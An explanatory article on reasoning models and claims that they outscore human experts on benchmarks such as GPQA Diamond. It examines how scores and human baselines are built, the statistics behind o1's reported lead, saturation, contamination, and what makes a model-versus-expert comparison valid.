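# Reasoning models that outscore human experts on technical benchmarks

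## Reasoning models, benchmarks and human baselines

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1 and reported that o1 had outscored PhD holders on a test of physics, biology and chemistry. Similar claims have followed for mathematics, programming and medicine. Each claim compares a model's score on a set of tasks with the score of a group of people, and both scores depend on choices that don't fit in a headline.

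### From chat models to reasoning models

Chat models and reasoning models both start as neural networks trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two further stages that developers conventionally use for chat models. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on questions paired with good answers, many of them written by people. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model is trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

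Training for reasoning changes what a model is rewarded for. OpenAI disclosed little about its method except that it applied reinforcement learning to the chain of thought, meaning the written intermediate steps. DeepSeek published much more. It trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without supervised fine-tuning. For each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, it sampled 16 attempts, each with reasoning followed by a final answer. A program checked the final answer or ran the code, and the reasoning was not graded.

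The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward r with those of the other attempts at the same problem by computing (r − mean) / standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0 (ignoring a second reward for putting the answer in the required format). The mean is 0.25, so each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable.

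During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its outputs also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent, although the training included no worked examples of a solver doubling back. DeepSeek's explanation, which seems plausible, is that human-written solutions usually leave out the checking and the false starts, so a model that imitates them never learns to do either. R1-Zero didn't learn to reason entirely from scratch, though, because the underlying model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including, as DeepSeek acknowledges, web pages full of answers generated by OpenAI's models.

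The method needs a reliable checker. DeepSeek used only rule-based checks for reasoning tasks because a learned reward model is easier to exploit. For tasks such as writing, which have no reliable check, it used human-annotated data and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Most benchmarks need a checker too, so most of the reinforcement learning for reasoning models has been on roughly the kind of task that benchmarks contain. Their benchmark scores may well run somewhat ahead of their ability on other tasks, though the size of any gap has to be measured.

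The other novelty concerns test-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question rather than the computation its developer used to train it. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, plots accuracy on the AIME against test-time compute on a logarithmic axis. Accuracy climbs steadily, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute. A model can use the extra compute for a longer chain of thought or for more attempts. GPT-4o, OpenAI's chat model at the time, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when the most common of 64 answers counted, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts.

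Several developers had adopted the technique by the time the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) appeared. With it, a model has no single score on a benchmark, because the result depends on how many tokens the model may use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models token budgets ten to a thousand times larger than benchmarks usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many disciplines, they allowed five million tokens per question instead of the usual 64,000 or so. Scores on this benchmark and on FrontierMath, which includes research-level mathematics problems, kept rising well past the usual limits. The team, based mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares a tight budget to examining a human expert under severe time pressure.

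### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, drew up 46 criteria for a good one from the literature and from interviews with people who build and use them. On their list, the builders define the ability they mean to test, explain how the tasks bring it out, and involve experts in the field. They also publish reference points: the score that random guessing would earn, the human level, and the floor and ceiling of the scale. Reuel and colleagues graded 24 benchmarks this way and found that most gave no statistical significance for their results. (Whether the tasks do measure the intended ability is a separate problem, called construct validity.)

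Multiple choice is the simplest format, but even here the scoring software matters. GPQA Diamond, the science test in OpenAI's claim about o1, offers four options per question, so blind guessing earns 25%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, found that the model Yi-34B-Chat scored 15%, worse than guessing. The model often failed to put its answer in the required form, and the scorer gave no credit for anything else.

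Short answers remove most of the reward for guessing. An AIME answer is a number, so a program can compare it with the key. A correct answer to a Humanity's Last Exam question may be worded in several ways, so McFadyen and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each answer matched. For programming tasks, the benchmark runs the submitted code against automatic tests, which check its behaviour directly but only in the cases they cover.

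Longer work needs grading, and in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, a language model does this using a rubric that physicians wrote for each conversation. The reliability of such judges depends on the material. For mathematical proofs, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared inexpensive automated judges with human verdicts on 600 held-out proofs and found 87 to 88% agreement. That figure is less impressive than it looks because the humans had failed 379 of the proofs, so a judge that failed every proof without reading it would have agreed with them 63% of the time.

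### Counting attempts

Language models normally pick their words with some randomness, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. For example, it might answer correctly in three of ten attempts.

Its pass@1, the share of tasks solved with a single attempt each, is 3/10 on this problem, or 30%. Evaluators average several attempts only to make the estimate more stable. *Light-R1* (2025) reports that repeated evaluations of the same model differed by more than 3 percentage points with 16 or fewer attempts per question, but by only around 1 point with 64. A two-point lead of one model over another may therefore be noise if it is based on a handful of attempts.

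Pass@k is the share of tasks solved by at least one of k attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are right, the standard estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the model above, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The same model is right on less than a third of single attempts, and its score is higher here only because pass@5 counts a problem as solved if any of five attempts is right.

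The consensus score uses the most frequent answer among many samples as the model's answer. If the three right attempts give 12 and no wrong answer appears more than twice, the problem scores 100%. If four wrong attempts agree on 15, the problem scores 0%.

A user can find the consensus answer by counting votes, without knowing which answer is right, whereas pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k samples is correct, and someone still has to identify that sample. The two scores can differ widely. On the mathematics problems of *HARP* (2024), one set of samples gave a pass@1 of 57.3%, a consensus score of 66.3% over 64 samples, and a pass@64 of 85.7%. Pass@k is close to meaningless on multiple-choice questions, since eight random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer about 90% of the time. *ProxyThinker* (2025) dropped all multiple-choice items from its pass@k test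 for this reason.

### Harness, saturation, contamination

The harness is the software around a model in a test: prompts, tools, memory and retry rules. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI measured 55% (±3 points) over 16 runs of the same model. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings but couldn't identify which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts.

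A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the attainable maximum that it no longer separates systems. Suppose the five best models score 96, 96, 95, 95 and 94% on a test of 100 questions. The gap between first and fifth is 2 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 3, so the ranking is almost uninformative. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by its standard error. By design, the index reduces the influence of test size, treating 100 questions as if they were 10, so the invented example scores 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 60 benchmarks examined, 29 scored 0.7 or more.

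The index can also be high when the leading models cluster at a low score. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, since a better model could still score clearly higher. They also exclude human performance from their definition of saturation. Models can pass the human level on a benchmark and still have plenty of room to differ from one another, so whether they outscore experts is a separate question from whether the benchmark is saturated.

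Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose a model would get 60% on 100 unseen questions. If its training data included 20 of them with their answers, and it reproduced all 20, it would score 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68%. Developers try to filter out such material. DeepSeek removed training text that shared a run of ten consecutive units with any evaluation question or solution, including about six million texts in mathematics alone. It acknowledges that the filter can't catch paraphrases and that material from benchmarks released before 2024 may remain in the training data.

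### What a human baseline consists of

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, asks evaluators to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also asks for the time allowed, the resources available (such as internet access), what motivated participants to try hard, and the uncertainty around the result. People, like models, can score below their ability if they are tested poorly. Bored participants with little time and no search engine produce a low baseline, which makes the model look better by comparison.

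*SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the outcomes of experiments, recruited the experts for its human baseline separately from those who helped to build the test. Of the baseline participants, 74.4% held doctorates, 17.9% master's degrees and 7.7% bachelor's degrees. The organisers matched each person's field to the questions. They also had everyone answer a second time with background material, because the models had received the same two rounds. The design was fairly careful, but about a quarter of the participants had no doctorate, which may matter to readers who take "expert" to mean someone with one.

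### What "outperforms experts" leaves open

A model has benchmark superiority when it scores above a human baseline on one benchmark. This does not by itself mean that the model has greater general ability. OpenAI similarly cautioned that, although o1 was better at some problems that a PhD holder would be expected to solve, this did not make it more capable than a PhD holder in all respects. The claim "the model outperforms experts" therefore leaves at least five details unspecified.

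Whether a model outscores human experts depends partly on which experts it is compared with. A chart in *DeepSeek-R1* includes human scores for three tests. The AIME score is for the average competitor, usually a teenager, and the Codeforces score is for the average participant on that programming contest site. The GPQA score is for people with PhD-level qualifications and access to the web. DeepSeek's model beat the first two groups and lost to the third.

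The comparison also depends on which questions people answer. They may answer the whole test, a random sample of it, or only the questions in their own field, while the model usually answers every question.

Test conditions include the time, tools, and number of tries allowed. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, a version of o1 scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile, with 50 submissions per problem, the same limit the human contestants had. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

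The next step is to summarise the scores. The human score might be the mean, the median, the best individual score or the vote of a panel, and the model's score might be pass@1 or consensus. The last step is to calculate the margin between the two and check whether it is larger than the uncertainty in both scores.

Published comparisons differ on all five, and a hypothetical example shows how much the last two can matter. Five specialists take a 100-question test and score 48, 55, 62, 70 and 90, for a mean of 65. A model scores 74.

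| Comparison | Human score | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five | 65 | +9 |
| Median of the five | 62 | +12 |
| Best of the five | 90 | −16 |

The model scored 74, which is above the average of the five experts tested but well below the best of them. Because there were only five experts and their scores varied so much, the 95% confidence interval for the mean of all such specialists runs from about 45 to 85. The model's score lies well inside that range, so this test can't settle whether it would beat the average for the profession.

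## The first claim: o1 against PhD holders on GPQA Diamond

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI claimed that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" in science, and called it the first model to beat human experts on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark behind the claim. o1 led by about 7 percentage points on 198 multiple-choice questions. A lead of that size can easily depend on how OpenAI arrived at the scores for o1 and the experts.

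### The test

GPQA is short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions and tried to make them hard to answer with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field got only 34% right, despite having unrestricted web access and spending an average of over 30 minutes per question. Experts who had a PhD in the field, or were working towards one, got 65%. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review of the tasks on which AI has passed expert baselines, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report that the experts' score rises to 74% after discounting errors they later spotted themselves.

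Diamond is a 198-question subset of GPQA. A question qualified if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most non-experts got it wrong. Vals AI tests models independently, and its results page, *GPQA Diamond*, includes a sample question. Two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the solver has to pick the energy difference that would let a physicist tell them apart: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. The uncertainty principle blurs each state's energy by roughly ħ (the reduced Planck constant) divided by its lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, that is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and 10⁻⁴ is the only option larger than that. The arithmetic takes one line, but a solver who doesn't know the relation may not know what to look up.

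The published human scores, 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, are for the full set of 448 questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a leaderboard from another independent evaluator, wrongly applies them to the 198 Diamond questions. According to Vals AI, at most one of three non-experts could answer a Diamond question correctly, so non-experts average at most 33% on the subset. The experts who checked the questions must have scored far above 65% on it, because their correct answers were a condition for including a question. This selection inflates their Diamond score, so a fair human baseline needs new experts.

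### The experts in OpenAI's comparison

OpenAI recruited new experts, all with PhDs, and reported that o1 outscored them on GPQA Diamond. It cautioned that this did not mean o1 was more capable than they were in all respects.

In the text of its announcement, OpenAI doesn't state how many experts took part, what they scored, how long they had or whether they could search the web. It also doesn't state whether chemists answered only the chemistry questions. That could matter a great deal, since a chemist answering a physics question is in much the same position as the non-experts who got 34% on the full set.

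The best source for the experts' score is a later OpenAI post, *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), which gives GPT-4's 39% on GPQA alongside an "expert baseline of 70%". OpenAI doesn't explain there how the baseline was measured. It is probably the score of the experts recruited in 2024, since it matches neither of the two figures published for the full set, 65% and 74%. The calculations below use the 70% figure.

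If so, it is a little puzzling that the new experts got about 30% wrong on questions that two earlier experts had answered correctly. Part of the explanation may be luck, since an expert who narrows four options down to two and then guesses will be right half the time. The new experts' fields may also have been further from each question's topic, or they may have had less time or less reason to try hard. If they were rushed or poorly matched to the questions, 70% understates what PhD holders can do, and o1's lead is partly due to the test conditions.

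### Three subjects in one score

OpenAI published o1's score for each subject, along with the scores of its chat model GPT-4o.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o, pass@1 | o1, pass@1 | o1, consensus of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 64.7% | 65.6% |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 69.2% | 68.4% |
| All | 198 | 50.6% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

OpenAI's table omits the question counts, but they can be worked out from the consensus scores. Each consensus answer is either right or wrong, so each percentage must correspond to a whole number of correct answers. The scores fit 81 of 86 in physics, 61 of 93 in chemistry and 13 of 19 in biology, and the three totals add up to 198.

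o1 outscored the experts overall because of its physics results. On single attempts, it got about 80 of the 86 physics questions right. It averaged 65.5% on the other 112 questions, below the experts' overall score of 70%. If physics had made up less than about a sixth of the test, o1 would have scored under 70% overall.

We can't tell whether the chemists beat o1, because the text of the announcement doesn't give expert scores by subject. Chemistry was also GPT-4o's weakest subject by a wide margin, so the chemistry questions may be harder. If they are also harder for people, the chemists may have scored below 65% too. The physics lead looks the most secure of the three. If the physicists had matched o1's 92.8%, the chemists and biologists would have had to average only about 53% to bring the experts' overall score down to 70%.

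The biology results provide almost no evidence because there are only 19 questions. A single answer changes the score by more than 5 points, and the 95% interval around o1's 69.2% is about 21 points either way. The data therefore support a clear statement about only one of the three sciences the headline covers.

o1's gain over GPT-4o also varied by subject, with 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. This fits what is known about how reasoning models learn, because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers should help most on questions that need a long calculation. But the biology figure is too noisy for us to put much weight on this pattern.

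### How firm is a lead of seven points?

OpenAI's narrowest claim, that o1 outscored those particular experts on those questions, needs no statistics. But most readers will have taken it to mean that o1 would beat PhD holders on questions of this kind. Under that reading, the 198 questions are a sample, and a different sample would have produced somewhat different scores.

A rough calculation treats the two scores as if o1 and the experts had each answered a separate random sample of 198 questions. The standard error of a proportion p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n):

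- o1: √(0.773 × 0.227 / 198) = 0.030
- experts: √(0.70 × 0.30 / 198) = 0.033
- difference: √(0.030² + 0.033²) = 0.044

o1 leads by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors in each direction) from about −1.3 to 15.9. The result favours o1, but the interval narrowly includes zero, so a tie remains possible.

o1 and the experts answered the same questions, so a better calculation would pair their answers. Questions that both got right, or both got wrong, don't show who is better. The comparison depends on the number that only o1 got right (b) and the number that only the experts got right (c). The standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, where n is the total number of questions.

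Suppose for simplicity that there is one human answer per question, and that o1 got 153 right and the humans 139. If o1 alone was right on 24 questions and the humans alone on 10, the interval runs from about 1.4 to 12.8 points and excludes zero. If those counts were 59 and 45, the totals would be the same, but the interval would run from about −3 to 17 points. The narrower interval seems more likely because hard questions tend to be hard for everyone, though o1's uneven results across subjects raise some doubt about that. The announcement doesn't include the question-by-question results needed to settle it.

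Variation among the experts widens the interval. Suppose OpenAI recruited ten experts who each answered about 20 questions, and their true abilities varied with a standard deviation of 12 points (all three numbers are invented). A different ten would then have had a noticeably different average, and the interval for the lead, without pairing, would run from about −4 to 19. Fewer experts or more variation would widen it further.

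### One expert or several

o1's consensus score of 78.0% is slightly higher than its pass@1, and OpenAI's bar chart shows it as a shaded region alongside the solid pass@1 bars. A comparison of that score with individual experts gives the model 64 votes on each question and the human one.

Even a few more votes could raise the experts' score considerably. If three experts are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). Their majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, about the same as o1's consensus score. A majority of five such experts would be right 83.7% of the time.

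Real experts aren't independent, because they have read the same textbooks and miss some of the same questions. If all three missed the same 30% of questions, voting wouldn't raise their score, so a real panel would probably score between 70% and 78.4%. o1 may well have beaten a panel of three, but by less than it beat a typical individual.

o1's own attempts illustrate how much independence matters. If its 64 attempts at each question had been independent, with a 77.3% chance of success each time, the most common answer would almost always have been right. Voting in fact added only 0.7 points. o1 evidently gave the same wrong answer again and again on the questions it missed. On the AIME, the mathematics contest, voting had added 9 points. For GPQA Diamond, it therefore hardly matters which of o1's two scores one uses. What matters more is whether the human side is one person or several.

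OpenAI's table gives o1-preview, the early version that the public could use, a consensus score of 78.3%, slightly higher than the 78.0% for o1 itself. But o1-preview's scores by subject add up to 147 correct answers, or 74.2%, while o1's add up to 155, or 78.3%. The most likely explanation is an error in the table. The programmer Simon Willison took live notes when OpenAI presented its next model, o3, in December 2024, and recorded a chart with the same 78.3% and 78.0% next to 87.7% for o3. According to his notes, all three figures were labelled as accuracy, with no mention of voting. Consensus scores can easily lose their label in this way and then be compared with the scores of single attempts or single people.

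### Can outsiders reproduce the model's score?

Vals AI reran GPQA Diamond on o1 and measured 73.2%, lower than OpenAI's result. This may be because Vals AI used prompts modelled on those in the original GPQA paper, while OpenAI ran o1 with the maximum test-time compute. Vals AI's score reduces o1's lead over the 70% human baseline from 7 points to about 3, which is well within the noise.

A gap of that size isn't typical. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's GPQA Diamond score with its own. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch AI measured 84.8%. DeepSeek reported 71.5% for R1, and Epoch AI measured 71.7%. Meta's score for Llama 4 Maverick exceeded Epoch AI's by 2.8 points, the largest such gap. None of the differences was statistically significant,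 and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

That conclusion rests on a rather lenient test. Epoch AI's standard errors of 2 to 3 points mostly reflect which questions happen to be in the benchmark. That doesn't affect this comparison, because the developer and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions. A developer could overstate its score by 3 points without failing the test. Mistral hadn't published a score for its model, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Six of the other seven developers reported higher scores than Epoch AI measured, and the average excess across all seven was 1.1 points. An error of about a point rarely changes a conclusion, and it is well below the 10-point gap that Epoch AI found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

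None of this checks the human score. Margondai and colleagues observe that most of the strongest claims that models beat experts come from the developers themselves, and give those claims less weight. They count GPQA among the more defensible cases, partly because its questions were independently audited. That seems fair for the models that came after o1, but o1's result depends on a group of experts whom only OpenAI has tested.

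### From o1 to late 2026

When GPQA appeared in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39%. Ten months later, a model outscored the experts for the first time, according to OpenAI's figures, and scores kept rising. The figures in this table come from independent evaluators.

| Model | Announced | GPQA Diamond | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% | Vals AI |
| o1 | September 2024 | 73.2% | Vals AI |
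| o3 | December 2024 | 84.1% | Vals AI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.6% | Vals AI |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 91.7% | Vals AI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95.5% | Vals AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis |

The highest score on Artificial Analysis' list in October 2026 was 96.3%, or about 7 wrong answers out of 198, and some of those may have been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. The benchmark is now saturated. The top five scores on Vals AI's list are within 1.5 points, or three questions, of one another, and the company has stopped running the test on new releases.

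Newer models have appeared since, but other tests have become more prominent. Artificial Analysis still runs GPQA Diamond on new models but has dropped it from its Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on that index in October 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 on professional tasks such as chip design and legal work.

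A 26-point lead removes several of the doubts about the 2024 comparison, at least for current models. By the same rough calculation, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's lead over a 70% baseline runs from about 19 to 33 points. Adding the ten invented experts with their varying abilities widens it only to about 16 to 36. Matching 96.3% by vote would take 19 fully independent experts, each right 70% of the time. The split by subject also matters less. Even if all of GPT-6 Astra's errors were in chemistry, it would still score 92% there. Only biology, with 19 questions, is small enough for the total to mask a weak result.

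These later scores don't show whether o1 beat PhD holders in September 2024, which still depends on a lead of 3 to 7 points over a group OpenAI disclosed little about. That group's time, tools and motivation are uncertain in the later comparisons too, although poor conditions would now have to explain a much larger gap. They might explain a fair part of it. Experts in the field answered every Diamond question correctly when the benchmark was built, so the right specialist with enough time could presumably score much higher than 70%.

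A larger margin also doesn't rule out contamination. The questions have been public since 2023, so every model after o1 has had more opportunity to be trained on them. Epoch AI requires visitors to solve a CAPTCHA before reading its test logs, to keep bots from copying the questions into training data, but warns that models may have been trained on them anyway. A model that had memorised the answers would score close to 100%, as would one that could work them all out.

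GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA's multiple-choice questions, 22 points above the expert baseline, but it scored lower on FrontierScience, a harder benchmark that OpenAI introduced in December 2025. It scored 77% on the 100 short-answer questions, which were written by former science olympiad medallists and national team coaches. On the 60 research tasks, which scientists wrote to resemble problems a PhD scientist might meet in their own work, it scored 25%, where a pass required at least 7 of 10 points on a rubric. OpenAI had discarded some tasks that its own models could already solve, which pushes both FrontierScience scores down, and the announcement has no human scores for comparison.

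## What makes a comparison between a model and experts valid

When a model outscores experts on a test, it is tempting to conclude that it is better than they are at the work the test represents. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The people are experts in the subject of the test, and they are trying.
2. Both sides have comparable time, tools and instructions.
3. The summary of the scores (a mean, a median, a vote) suits the question.
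4. The tasks are a fair sample of the work.
5. A high score reflects the ability that the work requires.

If one of these assumptions is false, the conclusion may still be true, but the test is much weaker evidence for it. Errors can make the model look better than it is, as when the experts are tired, or worse, as when the instructions are confusing. Researchers in image recognition and language understanding ran into most of these problems years before reasoning models existed.

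### Earlier claims of human-level performance

In the ImageNet challenge, a yearly image-recognition contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. The winners' error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Two people who also took the test had error rates of 5.1% and 12.0%, so the 2014 winner, Google's GoogLeNet, was slightly worse than one and much better than the other. The organisers knew GoogLeNet's error rate to within about 0.3 points, but two people's results can't establish a human error rate nearly as precisely.

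The answer key had problems too. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that an automatic search proposed one label per image, and annotators confirmed or rejected it without knowing the other categories. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes a re-annotation in which roughly 20% of the images had more than one valid label. If a photograph shows a desk and a lamp, a person may name the desk when the key lists "lamp". A network trained on 1.2 million images labelled by the same process can learn which of the two the key usually lists. Allowing five guesses per image reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

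SuperGLUE is a set of ten English language-understanding tasks with a public leaderboard, on which the human baseline had dropped to eighth place by 2023. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how the benchmark's creators had measured that baseline. The best systems beat people on six of the ten tasks, but on almost every task people had answered only a small part of the test set, while the systems had answered all of it. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, people answered 100 questions, or about 3% of the test. They scored 89.0%, and the best system scored 92.4%. The standard error of the human score is about 3 points (√(0.89 × 0.11 / 100)), so the 3.4-point lead could easily be due to chance.

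Many of the people were crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay. They earned an average of $3.60 an hour on the reading test ReCoRD, while the rate on some other tasks was $23.75. On MultiRC, another reading test, people got 18.2% of the true-or-false items wrong, and nobody had published what they earned. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of such results.

The answer keys also contained plain errors. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key's answer to the question of whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true". In another key, "mass of the object" counts as correct and "the object's mass" counts as wrong. A careful reader loses points on items like these, whereas a system trained on similar data can learn the key's quirks.

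Some of the choices favoured the people, though. On most tasks, the human score came from a majority vote among several workers, which usually beats a typical individual, so it is hard to say how a fair comparison would have ended. Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman language understanding, but that nobody could claim the opposite either, because the right experiments didn't exist.

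### Experts who know the subject and try

Even qualified people can provide a poor baseline. The economist Jason Collins gives an example in his blog post *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (2024). Researchers gave ChatGPT 195 medical questions that physicians had already answered on Reddit. Independent raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the physicians'. The physicians were presumably writing for strangers in their spare time, so the result may reflect how little effort goes into a forum reply more than how much physicians know.

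To avoid a weak human baseline, researchers usually recruit people with the right specialism, pay them well and reward correct answers. This works for claims about ability but is less clearly right for claims about practice, because patients often get advice from a tired or rushed doctor. If a hospital wants to know whether a model would improve on the advice its patients now receive, it should compare the model with its doctors' ordinary advice, taken from its own consultations rather than from a forum.

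Fatigue also limits how much of a test one person can take. An algorithm doesn't tire, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, so researchers can run it on as many trials as they like. An expert who spent 30 minutes on each of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would need 99 hours. Organisers therefore either hurry the experts or split the questions among them, and splitting makes the scores harder to summarise.

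### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence, which is what a person, animal or machine knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does in a particular test. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply it whenever they compare people with machines.

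Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. Psychologists have tested them with puppet shows in which some objects rest on a surface and others float. Babies stare longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they do expect things to fall. They may drop toys because they have poor control over their hands.

A language model can fail a test for superficial reasons even when it has the competence being tested. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But as Millière and Rathkopf (2024) recount in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

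The opposite error is to infer competence from a good performance. The Winograd Schema Challenge contains sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small", and asks what is too small. Changing "small" to "large" changes the answer from the suitcase to the trophy, so the test seems to require some knowledge of how objects fit together. Language models had passed 90% by 2020. *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2024) reports that when researchers deleted the first half of each sentence, leaving fragments such as "because it's too small", the models still did better than chance, even though nobody can work out the answer from such a fragment. The models were relying partly on associations between words, like the one between "racecar" and "fast".

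Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers nearly always apply the distinction between performance and competence in one direction, explaining away a model's successes but accepting its failures at face value. Comparisons with experts should apply the distinction to the human score too. An expert who misses a question may not know the answer, or may have misread the question at the end of a long session. But researchers can easily excuse every human error as a slip and end up comparing the model with an ideal expert who doesn't exist. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence "anthropofabulation". The only good way to tell a slip from a gap in knowledge is to change the test conditions and see whether the score changes.

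### What equal conditions could mean

Ivanova recommends giving people and models the same conditions by default and justifying any difference. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, likewise recommends the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. This is a sensible starting point, but identical conditions can be much harder for one group than for the other.

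Firestone gives an example from vision. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but below a critical size their accuracy collapses. Neural networks' accuracy on the same patches fell only gradually, and the researchers concluded that people and networks recognise objects in fundamentally different ways. However, the patches had been chosen through experiments on people. When a second team chose patches to suit the networks, the networks' accuracy also collapsed at a critical size. The original test was misleading because it used the same images for people and networks.

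Firestone therefore allows researchers to equalise conditions by imposing human limits on the machine, imposing the machine's limits on people, or giving each side a version of the task that suits it. For instance, someone comparing a model with chemists could remove the model's search tool, forbid the chemists from sketching molecules, or let both sides work as they normally would.

For expert work, the main candidates are equal time, equal cost and normal tools.

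| What is equal | Question it addresses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Who does better by a deadline? | A model can run many copies at once |
| Cost | Which gives better results for the money? | Prices change, and someone has to check the model's work |
| Access to normal tools | Who does the job better as people now do it? | Many experts now use AI models at work |

Comparing a model and an expert at equal cost can greatly favour the model. Suppose, using invented figures, that an expert charges $120 an hour and spends half an hour on a question, while each attempt by the model costs 50 cents. The expert's $60 fee would buy 120 attempts by the model. Those attempts might raise the model's score a lot on one test and hardly at all on another, since voting across attempts helped o1 far more on the AIME than on GPQA Diamond.

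To support a claim about ability, a comparison should probably give the model ample tokens and the experts ample time. A small token budget can hide a model's competence, as Millière and Rathkopf point out, and a short time limit can hide an expert's. Evaluators could raise both limits until neither score improves much, and then compare the scores.

Whether to allow tools is more contentious. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because developers often don't disclose how the components fit together. They acknowledge that this makes the result depend on the harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. This seems a smaller problem for a claim about expert work than for one about intelligence, because an employer rarely needs to know what an engineer can do without a calculator.

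No single set of conditions will satisfy everyone, but a comparison doesn't need perfect equality if the result holds under several reasonable sets of conditions. If a model leads when the experts have 10 minutes and no search engine, and still leads when they have two hours and the internet, time and tools probably don't explain the lead. If the lead disappears, the result supports only the claim that the model outscores experts who have little time and no search engine.

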